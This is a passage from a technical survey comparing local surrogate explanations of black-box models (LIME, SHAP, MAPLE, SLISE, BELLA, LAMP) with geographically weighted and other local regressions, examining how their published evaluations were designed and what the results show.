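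In the first version the outcome was linear in all four inputs, which is what GWR assumes. GWR had an R² of 0.989 and MGWR 0.992, and both recovered the coefficients accurately. GeoShapley, applied to a neural network with an R² of 0.956, gave noisy coefficients. They resembled MGWR's after Liu smoothed them with GWR, which is itself a local regression at observed inputs, here with Shapley values as the responses. In the linear case, explaining the neural network therefore took more work and gave similar coefficients.

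The second version squared the third input and cubed the fourth. The neural network's R² was 0.97 on its training data and 0.51 on test data, and a gradient-boosting model's values were 0.96 and 0.48. An analyst who saw only the training R² would have thought this network as good as the one in Li's simulation, although this network had to learn a harder function from fewer than half as many cases. MGWR's R² was 0.81, but this also appears to be an in-sample figure, so it doesn't show that MGWR would have predicted new cases better.

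GWR, MGWR and GeoShapley all failed to recover the cosine pattern in the coefficient β of the squared input. As before, GWR and MGWR failed because the best straight line through βx² is flat whatever β is. Liu's target, β, is also not the slope of either the squared or the cubed term. The slope of βx² is 2βx, which averages zero over the inputs, so a method that reports a flat line gets the average slope right but misses the curve. The average slope of βx³ is 3β, so a perfect estimate of it would look three times too high when compared with β.

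Liu's method trains a separate black box around each grid point, using GWR's distance weights, and then explains each one. With LIME as the explainer, the results tracked the coefficients of the other three inputs better than GWR, MGWR or GeoShapley did. Only an importance score for trees, which ignores the direction of an effect, followed the cosine pattern well.

Liu also tried 28 kinds of model in this framework and compared their R² with the average correlation between recovered and true coefficients. A random forest and a bagging model, which both average many trees, had R² values of 0.701 and 0.707 but correlations of 0.637 and 0.366. A histogram-based boosting model and a penalised linear regression had R² values of 0.456 and 0.454 but correlations of 0.072 and 0.427. In both pairs, choosing the model with the higher R² would have given worse coefficients.

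### MGWR and XGBoost on the same counties

In the 2025 chapter, Li compared the two approaches on real data, for which the true slopes are unknown. Both modeled the Democratic share of the two-party vote in 3,108 US counties in 2020, using seven inputs such as the shares of Black residents and of people with a bachelor's degree. XGBoost had a cross-validated R² of 0.933, and MGWR had an in-sample R² of 0.933. The two approaches produced maps with similar regional patterns in the slopes for the three most important inputs. For example, population density had a stronger positive association with the Democratic vote in the northern central states than elsewhere.

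This agreement is some evidence that the patterns are in the data, because the two methods make different assumptions. The evidence is weakened by Li's use of GWR to smooth the XGBoost slopes before mapping them, which may account for some of the similarity. XGBoost also showed S-shaped effects of education and of the share of Black residents, steepest at middle values, which MGWR could not show because it fits straight lines.

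### Why a map is a favourable setting

In these simulations, the choice of m partly determines which method does best. Liu's linear case uses the same equation as GWR, while Li's simulation includes a curve that MGWR cannot represent. Researchers sometimes match the truth to the method on purpose. *M-SGWR* (2026) extends MGWR by weighting cases by similarity as well as distance, and one of its tests uses coefficients that depend only on distance, to check that the method then ignores similarity. The surfaces in these studies are mostly smooth, which helps neural networks and other smooth models. Kiv cautions that the best-performing networks might not suit sharp or discontinuous effects.

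A neighbourhood on a map also avoids the curse of dimensionality. In Li's simulation, a circle with a radius of five grid steps contains 81 cases, which is plenty for MGWR's five coefficients. If the regression were also local in the four inputs, with a window a quarter as wide as each input's range, it would have only about 0.3 cases (81 × 0.25⁴). MGWR can do without this second kind of locality only because it assumes that the inputs' effects are linear at each location. It fails on the U-shape because of that assumption, so the failure doesn't show that a regression local in every input would fail in the same way.

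GeoShapley's success does not automatically carry over to LIME either. Dividing a Shapley value by the input's distance from its average gives the slope of a straight line between the average and the input, which may be far apart, whereas a narrow surrogate gives the slope at the input. In the earlier model, x + 0.05 sin(40x), the true slope is 1. At x = 0.55, a surrogate of width 0.01 has a slope of −0.97, but the Shapley calculation gives 0.96 because the wave hardly affects the overall rise from the average to that point. The Shapley calculation becomes unstable close to the average, giving 5.8 at x = 0.51. This instability is one reason to smooth such slopes before mapping them.

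### How often researchers read explanations as evidence about data

Outside geography, the largest test is in *From Model Explanation to Data Misinterpretation*, which Wang and colleagues revised in 2026. They first reviewed 181 business research papers that made substantial use of SHAP or LIME. SHAP appeared in 94% of them and LIME in 13%. Of the 181 papers, 42.5% treated explanations of a model as evidence about how inputs relate to real outcomes. The share was 16.1% among the 56 papers from leading journals, which implies that it was just over half among the rest.

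A typical paper trains a model to predict which customers will leave, then states that an input makes customers more likely to leave, when the explanation only shows that the input raises the predicted probability. Wang and colleagues counted such statements even if they claimed only an association, but did not count papers that limited their conclusions to the model. Human readers and a language model classified each paper, and the researchers re-examined the disagreements. The criteria were strict, but one requires a severity score of 4 on a scale that, as printed, stops at 3, so others could not repeat the classification exactly. The researchers also stopped searching once they had found 150 suitable papers, and added others from leading journals, so the percentages describe this collection better than business research as a whole.

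### Direction and strength in 81 datasets

To find out how risky this reading is, Wang and colleagues defined two scores. The direction score covers one input at a time:

1. Take a case and change the input by a small step, with the other inputs fixed.
2. Note whether the explanation implies a rise or a fall. For SHAP, this is the change in the Shapley value. For LIME, it is the coefficient times the step.
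3. Note whether the true function rises or falls.
4. Repeat over cases and steps, and record the share of agreements. If the true change is negligible, the explanation agrees only if its own change is small too.

The strength score compares two rankings of the inputs by importance, using a rank correlation that runs from −1 to 1. One ranking comes from applying an explainer to the trained model f̂, and the other from applying the same explainer to the true function. Since the explainer's distortions affect both rankings, they tend to cancel, so a low score is mainly a sign of error in f̂.

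The 81 datasets cover every combination of 10, 20 or 30 inputs; 0, 5 or 10 squared terms; 0, 5 or 10 interactions; and a correlation of 0, 0.5 or 1 between one pair of inputs. The coefficients were random numbers between −1 and 1. Each dataset had 5,000 cases with yes-or-no outcomes that depended on whether a slightly noisy score was above zero. The researchers searched several families of models for the best one, then averaged the scores over the five inputs with the largest explanation values.

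Both explainers did well on average, and SHAP did better than LIME. LIME's average direction score was at least 0.9 except when the steps were very large, which is reasonable for a method that estimates local slopes. But both had a long tail of bad results. In the worst datasets, LIME's direction score fell to about 0.5, no better than guessing, and SHAP's strength score also fell to about 0.5. Someone with one real dataset has no direct way to tell whether its results fall in that tail.

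The study did not fit a local regression to the same data, so these results don't show that one would have been safer. With 5,000 cases, a regression local in all 10 to 30 inputs would have had too few nearby cases. An ordinary logistic regression would have had the correct form for the nine datasets without squared terms or interactions.

### What accuracy adds

For each dataset, Wang and colleagues also trained three models in each of four accuracy bands between 70% and 90%. SHAP's direction score rose by 0.104 on average with each increase of five percentage points in accuracy, but models of almost equal accuracy still ranked the inputs differently. Wang and colleagues conclude that high accuracy is necessary but not sufficient for an explanation to describe the data.

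These results and Liu's pairs of models strongly support calling high accuracy "insufficient", but "necessary" is too strong, because low accuracy can come from noise in the outcomes as well as from a poor model. In their own demonstration, they simulated people deciding whether to download an app, with a linear true function, and XGBoost predicted 72% of the decisions correctly. When they reduced the noise, similar models reached at least 98%. No model could have come close to 98% in the noisy version, even one equal to m with exactly the right slopes. Accuracy should therefore be judged by how far f̂ falls short of the best achievable accuracy, which researchers know in a simulation but seldom know for real data.

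### Correlated inputs

Among the properties of the data, correlation between inputs lowered the scores the most, even though only one pair of inputs was correlated. Squared terms and interactions lowered them less, and the number of inputs had little effect.

At a correlation of 1, however, the second input is an exact copy of the first. Suppose the true score rises by 0.8 per unit of the original and falls by 0.3 per unit of the copy. We can learn from the data only that the score rises by 0.5 when both inputs rise by one unit. A model that assigns a slope of 0.25 to each predicts perfectly but has the wrong direction for the copy. A local regression on the outcomes can't separate the two effects either. Since 27 of the 81 datasets contain such a copy, no method could have avoided some of the bad results with those data.

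When two inputs are highly but not perfectly correlated, a regression's standard errors reflect the ambiguity about their separate effects. At a correlation of 0.9, these errors are about 2.3 times as large as with uncorrelated inputs. *GWRBoost* notes that the risk from correlated inputs is greater in small neighbourhoods, and that some versions of GWR add a ridge or lasso penalty to steady the coefficients. A black box settles on one way to use the two inputs during training, and its explanation doesn't show that the data left their separate effects ambiguous.

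Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, describe how this happens in boosted trees. If the first tree happens to split on one of two similar inputs, it removes part of their shared signal. Later trees fit what remains, which slightly favours the input already used, and this advantage grows over thousands of trees. They simulated a group of five inputs with correlations of 0.9 and equal true effects. The largest member's share of the group's importance kept growing as they added trees to a single model, but stayed flat when they averaged over independently trained models with the same total number of trees.

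Averaging also made the rankings more reproducible. Stability between repeated runs was about 0.98 for averages of independent models, 0.958 for the best single model and 0.938 for one very large model. But a reproducible ranking can still be wrong. Caraker and colleagues count an explanation as accurate if it divides importance equally within a group of correlated inputs, and they state that they chose this target. In a real dataset, one of the five inputs might be the only one that matters, and equal division would then be wrong.

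### Agreement between models as a warning

An analyst can't compute direction or strength scores without knowing m, so Wang and colleagues looked for a substitute. For each dataset, they took ten models from the Rashomon set and measured how much the models agreed, either in their predictions or in how their explanations ranked the inputs. They then correlated this agreement with the scores across datasets.

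| Type of agreement | Correlation with direction score | Correlation with strength score |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP rankings | 0.326 | 0.792 |
| Predictions (SHAP scores) | 0.344 | 0.088 |
| LIME rankings | 0.217 | 0.695 |
| Predictions (LIME scores) | 0.131 | 0.023 |

Disagreement between rankings is a useful warning that the order of importance may be wrong. Agreement between predictions is almost no help with this, because models can make the same predictions while relying on different inputs. For direction, which is closer to what someone reading a slope wants to know, the highest correlation with agreement is 0.344, so agreement accounts for only about 12% of the variation in the scores. If ten models all rank floor area first, an analyst still knows little about whether its slope at one house has the right sign.

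It is also unclear whether averaging the ten explanations helps. According to the paper's main text, averaging improved SHAP's direction scores, but according to the appendix, it significantly lowered them and improved only LIME's strength scores. In either case, the tail of bad results remained. Wang and colleagues recommend using explanations to propose hypotheses, then testing them with other methods. They approve of a restaurant study in which researchers used SHAP to find inputs that might affect survival, then estimated the effects separately with a method designed for causal questions.

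## Experiments on real datasets

The true regression function m is unknown for real datasets, so researchers can't check a fit's slopes against it. Most instead measure how well the fit predicts new outcomes or how closely it reproduces a model's outputs. A few replace the black box with a simple model whose coefficients they can read. They can then check whether a local fit describes that model correctly, but not whether it describes the true relationship in the data.

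### MAPLE on outcomes and on outputs

In 2018 Plumb and colleagues ran MAPLE, which takes its weights from a random forest, on both kinds of response. With K trees, the weight of training case i in the fit at x₀ is

w(xᵢ, x₀) = (1/K) Σₖ cₖ(xᵢ, x₀) / nₖ(x₀)

where cₖ is one if tree k puts the case in the same leaf as x₀ and zero otherwise, and nₖ is the number of training cases in that leaf. A house that shares a ten-house leaf with x₀ in half of the trees has a weight of 0.05. The analyst doesn't set a width. Trees split where the response changes, so the neighbourhood becomes narrow where the response is steep and stays wide along inputs that make no difference.

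MAPLE also selects inputs. It scores each input by how much the trees' first splits on that input reduce the variation in the response, totaled over all the trees, and ranks the inputs by score. It then tries the top input, the top two and so on, and keeps the number of inputs that gives the best predictions on a validation set.

Plumb and colleagues tested MAPLE on eight public datasets, using half the cases for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for testing. They standardised the outcomes, so a model that always predicts the mean has a typical error of about 1.

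| Dataset | Inputs | Linear regression | Random forest | MAPLE on outcomes | Support vector model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 8 | 0.446 | 0.416 | 0.381 | 0.390 |
| Communities | 103 | 0.781 | 0.745 | 0.688 | 0.761 |
| Crimes | 103 | 0.327 | 1.012 | 0.331 | 0.895 |
| Bike rentals | 15 | 0.000 | 0.204 | 0.000 | 0.200 |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.001 | 0.644 | 0.001 | 0.267 |
| Housing | 12 | 0.560 | 0.486 | 0.419 | 0.459 |
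| Music | 70 | 0.935 | 0.742 | 0.764 | 0.816 |
| Red wine | 12 | 0.814 | 0.780 | 0.778 | 0.807 |

MAPLE predicted at least as well as the forest on every dataset except Music, but its largest improvements over the forest aren't evidence for local fitting. Linear regression predicts bike rentals and happiness almost without error, so those outcomes must be nearly exact linear functions of the inputs, which a forest can only approximate in steps. Linear regression also does as well as MAPLE on Crimes. Fuel economy, Communities and Housing are better evidence, because MAPLE predicts more accurately than both linear regression and the forest on those datasets.

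In the other half of the experiment, the support vector model in the last column served as the black box. Plumb and colleagues fitted MAPLE to its outputs at the training cases and compared the result with LIME. To score the surrogates, they drew five points around each test case x₀ from a normal distribution and measured how closely each surrogate matched the model at those points. They did not score at x₀ itself because a surrogate with the right intercept and slopes of zero would get a perfect score there. The distribution's standard deviation, called the test radius here, was 0.1 in every standardised input, and they repeated the comparison at 0.25.

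| Dataset | Inputs | LIME's error at 0.1 | MAPLE's error at 0.1 | Significantly better at 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fuel economy | 8 | 0.282 | 0.150 | MAPLE |
| Happiness | 8 | 0.280 | 0.187 | MAPLE |
| Housing | 12 | 0.366 | 0.206 | MAPLE |
| Red wine | 12 | 0.295 | 0.204 | MAPLE |
| Bike rentals | 15 | 0.242 | 0.170 | Neither |
| Music | 70 | 0.326 | 0.304 | LIME |
| Communities | 103 | 0.338 | 0.323 | LIME |
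| Crimes | 103 | 0.183 | 0.232 | LIME |

At the smaller radius, MAPLE had lower error than LIME on seven datasets, and its higher error on Crimes was not statistically significant. At the larger radius, 0.25, LIME had lower error on the three datasets with the most inputs. Plumb and colleagues consider this radius unreasonably large when there are many inputs, with some justification. With 103 inputs, a typical test point at that radius is 2.5 standard deviations from the case being explained, compared with 0.7 for eight inputs. But MAPLE was barely ahead on Communities and Music even at the smaller radius, so distance can't fully explain LIME's advantage at the larger one.

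Sparse data probably account for much of the rest, although the experiment did not test this. On Communities, MAPLE had about 1,000 training cases for 103 inputs, many of which are presumably correlated. Such cases give little information about how the model responds when one input changes and the others stay the same. The test points vary every input independently, and LIME is fitted to points generated in much the same way. The further the test points lie from real communities, the more this should help LIME. If Plumb and colleagues had scored both methods at real communities, MAPLE might well have kept its lead.

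The results for Crimes also show that fidelity to a model reveals little about the data. LIME reproduced the support vector model more closely on this dataset than on any other, yet that model explains only about 20% of the variation in the outcome, while linear regression explains 89%. Anyone who read LIME's coefficients as evidence about crime would be relying on a model far less accurate than linear regression. MAPLE fitted to the outcomes is nearly as accurate as linear regression, but an analyst looking only at the fidelity scores would have had no reason to prefer it.

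Forest weights can also mislead where the response jumps. Plumb and colleagues simulated 200 cases whose outcome steps up and down along one of five inputs, trained a forest on them and fitted MAPLE to the forest's outputs. Most trees split at or near a jump, so almost all the heavily weighted neighbours of a nearby case lie on the same side of the jump as the case itself. The local slope can then be close to zero even though the input has a large effect. Plumb and colleagues suggest plotting the input's values among the most heavily weighted cases. If the values lie mostly to one side of x₀, there is probably a jump close by. If the valuation model has the $20,000 jump at 190 square metres described earlier, almost all the heavily weighted neighbours of the 186-square-metre house would be smaller than 190 square metres, and the plot would show an abrupt cut-off there.

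### SLISE and the particle jets

Björklund and colleagues tried SLISE on a table of cars, film reviews, images of handwritten digits, and particle jets from simulated proton collisions. SLISE fits a linear model to as many real cases as it can match within a tolerance, and the tolerance determines how local the explanation is. They chose the tolerance so that a linear model fitted to the whole dataset would match about half of the cases.

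The black box is a neural network that classifies jets, which are cone-shaped sprays of particles, by whether a quark or a gluon produced them. Each pixel in an image of a jet records the energy that passed through one part of the detector. LIME generates inputs by greying out patches of the image, which makes little sense here because it adds or removes particles and may violate the conservation of energy. The training data contained no such jets, so the network's outputs for them are close to arbitrary. SLISE avoids this problem by using only the jets in the dataset.

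For one jet that the network rated 84% likely to come from a quark, SLISE's coefficients showed that the jet's narrowness and high momentum favoured that answer. This agrees with physical theory, which predicts that gluons radiate more and so produce wider jets with more particles. But the agreement is better evidence about jets than about how the network classifies them. Any classifier that separates the two kinds well will give higher quark scores to narrow jets, whether it uses width or something correlated with width, and a regression on its outputs at real jets will find the association either way. Testing whether the network responds to width itself would require changing the width alone, and the laws of physics may not allow such a jet.

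Björklund and colleagues ran a test of this kind on the digits. SLISE's coefficients suggested that the network recognised a handwritten 2 by the horizontal stroke at the bottom. The researchers drew an image containing only such a stroke, and the network gave it a 66.3% probability of being a 2. This generated input provided more direct evidence of the network's behaviour than the regression did.

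They also compared SLISE with LIME and SHAP, using 10,000 generated inputs for each explanation by the other two methods and repeating every experiment 100 times. They used several measures:

- Local accuracy is the gap between the surrogate and the black box at x₀. SLISE and SHAP have no gap by construction. LIME's was sometimes larger than that of a single linear model for the whole dataset.
- Coverage is the share of real cases at which the surrogate comes within 0.1 of the black box. SLISE had the best coverage, but its algorithm maximises something very similar.
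- Stability is the surrogate's error at the nearest real neighbour of x₀. SLISE generally had the lowest error.
- Relevance is how far the black box's output moves when someone alters the inputs that the explanation ranks highest. SLISE did about as well as the others, and it was the only method that consistently found the right inputs in the jet images.

The relevance result is the most persuasive of these because its test uses altered inputs, which are never used to fit SLISE. Coverage and stability both score the surrogate at real cases, which suits a method fitted to real cases, just as Plumb and colleagues' wider test radius suited LIME. Both choices of test points are valid, but they address different versions of the model question.

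SLISE was less consistent between runs on the cars and the digits, where there were few cases relative to the number of inputs (each digit has 784 pixels). Finding the largest matching set exactly is computationally intractable, so the software finds a good approximation, and with few cases several quite different sets may be almost equally large. A surrogate fitted only to real cases can therefore have too little data, just as local regression can.

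### BELLA and the search for a large neighbourhood

Radulovic, Bifet and Suchanek (2023), in *BELLA*, dispense with queries altogether. Their method needs only a table of inputs with one number attached to each case. That number can be a model's output or a recorded outcome such as a sale price, so the same software can fit either a surrogate or a local regression. The steps are:

1. Standardise the numerical inputs and sort the cases by their distance from x₀.
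2. Start with the nearest cases, twice as many as there are inputs, and enlarge the neighbourhood step by step.
3. At each size, drop inputs that the others almost determine, select among the rest with the lasso, and refit by ordinary least squares with equal weights.
4. Keep the size with the highest lower confidence limit for a score ℜ.

The score is ℜ = 1 − δ/μ, where δ is the mean squared error of the fit and μ is the mean squared difference between predictions and responses when every prediction is paired with every case's response. For a least-squares fit with an intercept, ℜ equals 2R²/(1 + R²), so it increases with R². Using the lower confidence limit penalises small neighbourhoods, where R² is uncertain.

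Radulovic and colleagues compared BELLA with three other methods on 12 datasets, with a neural network as the black box.

| Method | Average rescaled error in reproducing f̂ | Share of training cases the explanation covers | Similarity to explanations of the five nearest cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 0 | 0% | 0.69 |
| MAPLE | 0.02 | 24.6% | 0.66 |
| BELLA | 0.05 | 49.5% | 0.85 |
| LIME | 0.10 | 3.8% | 0.75 |

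SHAP's error is zero because its contributions always add up to the prediction. Those contributions apply only to that prediction. BELLA also gave shorter explanations than MAPLE and SHAP. On a superconductor dataset with 81 inputs, BELLA used 14 inputs on average, compared with 81 for MAPLE and 70 for SHAP. The overall pattern was similar when the black box was a random forest.

Radulovic and colleagues consider broad coverage an advantage because users prefer explanations that hold for many cases. It is less clearly an advantage when the aim is to estimate a local slope. On a dataset of wind measurements, BELLA's neighbourhood contained every training case, so its "local" model was an ordinary linear regression on all the training data. Neighbouring cases naturally get similar explanations when their neighbourhoods are nearly the same.

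This preference for larger neighbourhoods calls for caution when the responses are recorded outcomes. Suppose prices rise by $1,400 per square metre, the noise has a standard deviation of $15,000, and floor areas are evenly spread. R² is then about 0.23 within 10 square metres of x₀ and 0.72 within 30, although the slope is the same in both neighbourhoods. R² is higher in the wider one because true prices vary more there, while the noise stays the same. BELLA would therefore tend to widen the neighbourhood even where m is somewhat curved. Leave-one-out cross-validation doesn't have this tendency, because it compares all widths by their errors on the same cases. The comparisons in *BELLA* use only model outputs, so they don't show how good its slopes are on noisy outcomes.

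Radulovic and colleagues also tested BELLA with a linear regression in place of the black box. Its explanations contained, on average, 85% of the regression's five most important inputs. When the responses are an exact linear function of the inputs, least squares recovers every coefficient from any neighbourhood with enough varied cases. The missing 15% were therefore probably lost in the steps that drop inputs.

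### Black boxes with known coefficients

Rahnama and colleagues ran a much larger check of this kind on 40 public datasets. They trained linear regressions on 20 of them, and logistic regressions and naive Bayes classifiers on the other 20. Each of these models adds up one term per input, though for the two classifiers the sum is the log-odds of a class rather than its probability. The size of a term is the input's true contribution to the model's output. They ranked the inputs by these contributions and used a rank correlation to compare this ranking with each explainer's.

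| Model being explained | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.885 | 0.920 |
| Logistic regression | 0.258 | 0.212 |
| Naive Bayes | 0.137 | 0.228 |

Rahnama and colleagues conclude that nobody should trust these explanations of classifiers when the stakes are high. Their result for logistic regression is odd, because they gave both explainers the log-odds, which are as linear in the inputs as the output of a linear regression. Grouping their published scores by type of input suggests that categorical inputs are responsible. On the six classification datasets with only numerical inputs, LIME's average score for logistic regression is 0.84 and SHAP's is 0.68. On the 14 that include categories, such as occupation, both averages are about 0.01.

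Some of this gap probably comes from how the study defines the true contribution. It turns each category into a column of ones and zeros, and multiplies the column's value by its coefficient. If location were an input, every suburb other than the Elmhurst house's own would contribute exactly zero. SHAP compares the house with the average, so it would lower the valuation a little for each expensive suburb the house isn't in. Both conventions are defensible, but they produce different rankings.

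Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, trained additive models, some with interactions between inputs, on housing, reoffending and credit data. They converted SHAP's values to each model's own convention before comparing them with the model's own contributions. They measured disagreement by the cosine distance, which is 0 when two sets of contributions point in the same direction and 1 when they are unrelated. SHAP's distance was at most 0.003 on these three datasets, while LIME's ranged from 0.06 to 0.95 and MAPLE's from 0.27 to 0.96.

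The test behind these figures favours SHAP, which calculates contributions directly. For LIME and MAPLE, the test multiplies each surrogate's slope by the input's value to get a contribution, which can give the wrong answer because the additive models contain curved effects. For an effect of x² at x = 1, the true contribution is 1, but a surrogate with exactly the right slope, 2, gets a contribution of 2. The figures therefore don't show that LIME and MAPLE estimate slopes badly.

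Carmichael and Scheirer also asked whether explainers that predict the model's output more accurately also assign contributions more accurately. The rank correlation between the two kinds of accuracy was nearly perfect for some combinations of data and model, but only 0.2 for an additive model of the credit data. When inputs are correlated, errors in different coefficients can offset each other, so high fidelity at real cases is weaker evidence that individual coefficients are accurate.

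### Whether better models get better explanations

Rahnama and colleagues also measured how the model's predictive performance affects the accuracy of its explanations. There is no strong reason to expect an effect, because this accuracy compares the explanation with the model and not with the outcomes. Their results were mixed:

- For naive Bayes, explanations improved with the model's test accuracy on both simulated and real data.
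- For logistic regression, they improved on simulated data and got worse on real data.
- For linear regression, they got worse on simulated data as the model improved. On real data, LIME's and SHAP's scores hardly changed.

The published scores for real data show only weak relationships between test accuracy and LIME's score. Across the 20 classification datasets, the correlation is about 0.42 for naive Bayes and −0.10 for logistic regression. The naive Bayes correlation falls to 0.27 without one insurance dataset, on which the model classified only 7% of cases correctly. With so few datasets, none of these correlations clearly differs from zero.

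Wang and colleagues, by contrast, found in simulations that SHAP's direction scores rose with the model's accuracy. They compared explanations with the true function, so errors in the model lowered the explanation's score, which they don't do here.

### Whether the black box is needed

The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that people should stop explaining black boxes in high-stakes decisions and use interpretable models instead. An explanation of a black box is wrong somewhere unless it matches the black box everywhere, in which case the black box is redundant. She adds that on structured data with meaningful inputs, an interpretable model is often just as accurate. Her argument is especially strong for questions about the data, because if a direct fit to the outcomes predicts as well as f̂, a surrogate for f̂ only adds another source of error.

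Plumb and colleagues' results support the premise about accuracy on seven of their eight datasets, where MAPLE fitted to outcomes did at least as well as a random forest. On the eighth, Music, boosted trees explained about 57% of the variation in the outcome, while the better of two versions of MAPLE explained 42%. An analyst who used only the direct fit there would lose a good deal of predictive accuracy and perhaps miss some real structure in m.

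MAPLE is also only partly interpretable. On Communities it used 54 inputs on average, and it relies on a whole forest to determine which cases count as neighbours. On Crimes, a linear regression predicts about as well as MAPLE and is closer to what Rudin recommends, although it too is complex, with up to 103 coefficients.

The main reply to Rudin is that many people who need an explanation didn't choose the model. The valuation firm has already used f̂ to price the house in Elmhurst, and a local regression on recent sales can't show the owner how f̂ uses floor area, however accurate the regression is.

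## When the data or the model are out of reach

The owner of the Elmhurst house may be able to get prices from the valuation firm's website but have no list of sales, while a researcher may have the sales but no way to query the model. In the table below, labelled data are real cases with recorded outcomes, unlabelled inputs are real cases without recorded outcomes, and a log pairs past inputs with f̂'s outputs for them.

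| What the analyst has | Possible fits | Possible checks |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Surrogate on generated inputs | Fidelity at generated inputs |
| Queries and unlabelled inputs | Surrogate on generated or real inputs | Fidelity at real inputs; whether generated inputs resemble real ones |
| Labelled data only | Local regression | Its predictions against held-out outcomes; nothing about f̂ |
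| A log of past outputs only | Surrogate on the logged inputs | Fidelity on logged cases left out of the fit |
| Everything | Both kinds of fit | All of the above, and the error of f̂ against outcomes |

Without outcomes, nobody can check f̂ against m, because f̂ returns the same outputs whether or not buyers pay the prices it predicts. Many audits fall between the last two rows because the auditor has a log and the outcomes for the same cases but can't query the model.

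### Surrogates without any data

LIME can work without the training data if it has the means and standard deviations it uses to draw numerical inputs and, according to its documentation, the training frequencies of any categories. According to the newer documentation, users can supply means, standard deviations, minimums and maximums instead of having the software compute them from data.

An analyst who doesn't have these statistics must guess them, and the guess affects the coefficients. In the earlier example, LIME's slope for the Elmhurst house converged to about $1,740 with an average floor area of 146 square metres. If the analyst entered an average of 166, the slope would converge to about $1,570. Drawing the queries around x₀ removes the need for an average, but the analyst still has to choose how widely to spread them.

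### Language models behind a query interface

Users can often reach commercial language models only through queries, and have no access to the training data. Chen, Ko and colleagues (2025), in *LAMP*, fit a local linear surrogate to such a model when it classifies a text, for example a film review as positive or negative. The surrogate's inputs are the model's own stated reasons:

1. Ask the model ten times for a probability and for reasons with importance weights. Have it condense the resulting 50 reasons into five, and ask for weights on those.
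2. Multiply the five weights by random factors close to one, send them back with the review, and record the new probability. Do this 50 times.
3. Regress the probabilities on the weights by ordinary least squares.

A language model can answer the same query differently each time, so the outputs of f̂ are noisy here, and the surrogate faces the same trade-off between noise and curvature as local regression. Chen and colleagues derive a best width for the perturbations:

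δ* = [9dσ² / (n‖H‖²)]^(1/(d+4))

Here d is the number of reasons, n the number of queries, σ² the noise variance and H the matrix of second derivatives. This is the earlier formula for local regression, with A = ‖H‖²/36 and B = 1. Discarding perturbations beyond δ* raised the average R² by between 0.01 and 0.16. Like cross-validation, the formula minimises the error in the fitted value, but users read the slopes.

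Chen and colleagues tested four models, including GPT-4.1-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, on film reviews, borderline-harmful prompts and hateful comments. Average R² ranged from 0.16 to 0.42. It was lower when the model was nearly certain, because the probability then barely changes and most of the remaining variation is noise. A version of LIME that deleted random words gave a similar range, 0.14 to 0.46.

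The two methods differed much more on rewritten texts. Chen and colleagues had a language model rewrite each text to shift the emphasis, then used the surrogate to predict the new probability. The mean squared error was between 0.004 and 0.076 for their method and between 0.13 and 0.72 for LIME. Always predicting 0.5 would give an error of at most 0.25, and LIME's error was higher than that in 8 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset. This is probably partly because 50 queries are too few for LIME. With 50 queries, least squares can't separate the effects of more than 49 words, and film reviews are usually longer.

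The low errors in *LAMP* are also less informative than they look. For each rewritten text, the language model generates both the new weights and the new probability, so a low error shows that its stated reasons and probabilities change together. It doesn't show that the reasons caused the classification, and Chen and colleagues don't claim it does.

Other surrogates use the words of the prompt as predictors. *Explaining Large Language Models with gSMILE* (2025) measures the distance between the model's outputs for the original prompt and an altered one, then regresses this distance on which words were kept. The coefficients therefore show how much each word affects the answer, but not in which direction. In *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026), the errors for the GPT and LLaMA models were smallest with 256 altered prompts, but R² was highest with 32. R² compares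 the error with the variation in the outputs, so it could have been higher with 32 prompts because the outputs varied more, which would not be a reason to make fewer queries.

### Queries unlike any real case

A prompt with random words missing is unlike most of what people write, and LIME's generated houses can be just as odd. Hooker and Mentch (2019), in *Please Stop Permuting Features*, explain what goes wrong with a common measure of importance when inputs are correlated. The measure is computed by shuffling one input's values among the cases and recording how much worse the model then predicts. If a dataset includes sex and pregnancy, shuffling either one can produce pregnant men, and the model has to extrapolate.

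In the simplest simulation, the outcome depends only on x₁, but x₁ and x₂ have a correlation of 0.9. All 200 training cases lie close to a diagonal, with both values low or both high. Near the diagonal, a random forest's output barely depends on x₂, as it should. In the empty corner where x₁ is high and x₂ is low, some trees return the average for cases with both values high and others the average for cases with both low, so the forest's output depends on x₂ as well. Neural networks fail differently, with outputs that vary far more between training runs in the corners than near the data.

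Hooker and Mentch also simulated ten inputs, of which the first five had equal effects. When the first two had a correlation of 0.9, the shuffling method ranked them above the other three for both forests and networks, and often above an input with a 20% larger effect. Linear regression kept the correct order because its slopes stay the same when it extrapolates.

They exempt LIME from this criticism because it examines f̂ close to real cases. The exemption is fair for a narrow neighbourhood but not for the default one. For example, if two of ten standardised inputs have a correlation of 0.9, their values differ by less than 0.88 standard deviations in 95% of real cases. LIME draws the two values independently. When it explains a case in which they are equal, with the bins switched off and the default width, about half of the weight falls on queries in which they differ by more than that.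 At a width of 0.2, less than 0.2% of the weight does.

More generally, a model may behave differently on generated inputs than on real cases.

One can reply that such queries are legitimate when the question is about the model. The forest in the simulation does respond to x₂ in the empty corners, so a surrogate that shows this response describes the forest correctly, although it would misdescribe the data. These outputs also matter if f̂ will receive such inputs. For example, if a clerk types one bedroom instead of four, the firm's model will price an improbable house.

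The reply is weaker when someone wants one slope for one house. A surrogate fitted over a wide range of inputs mixes how f̂ changes across plausible houses with how it changes across houses that nobody will ever submit, and the owner can't separate the two. An owner disputing ten square metres of floor area needs only queries close to the real house, and these stay plausible even when floor area and number of bedrooms are highly correlated. Whether an odd query is legitimate therefore depends on the range of inputs the question covers.

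Unlabelled inputs help here because they show which combinations of values occur, whereas the inputs' means and standard deviations contain no information about correlation. *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations* (Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues, 2026) proposes importance measures that reduce or eliminate extrapolation, for instance by generating an input's new values conditionally on the other inputs. This requires knowing or estimating how the inputs vary together.

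Another option is to query f̂ only at the unlabelled inputs, as DLIME and SLISE do. Tan, Caruana and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Global Additive Explanations for Neural Nets Using Model Distillation*, used such outputs to fit one curve per input variable for the whole model. In one check, they sorted blood oxygen and breathing rate in pneumonia data into bins before training a network. They then fitted curves to the network's outputs for real patients, using the original measurements and no generated patients, and the curves showed the network's steps at the edges of the bins.

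### A log without outcomes

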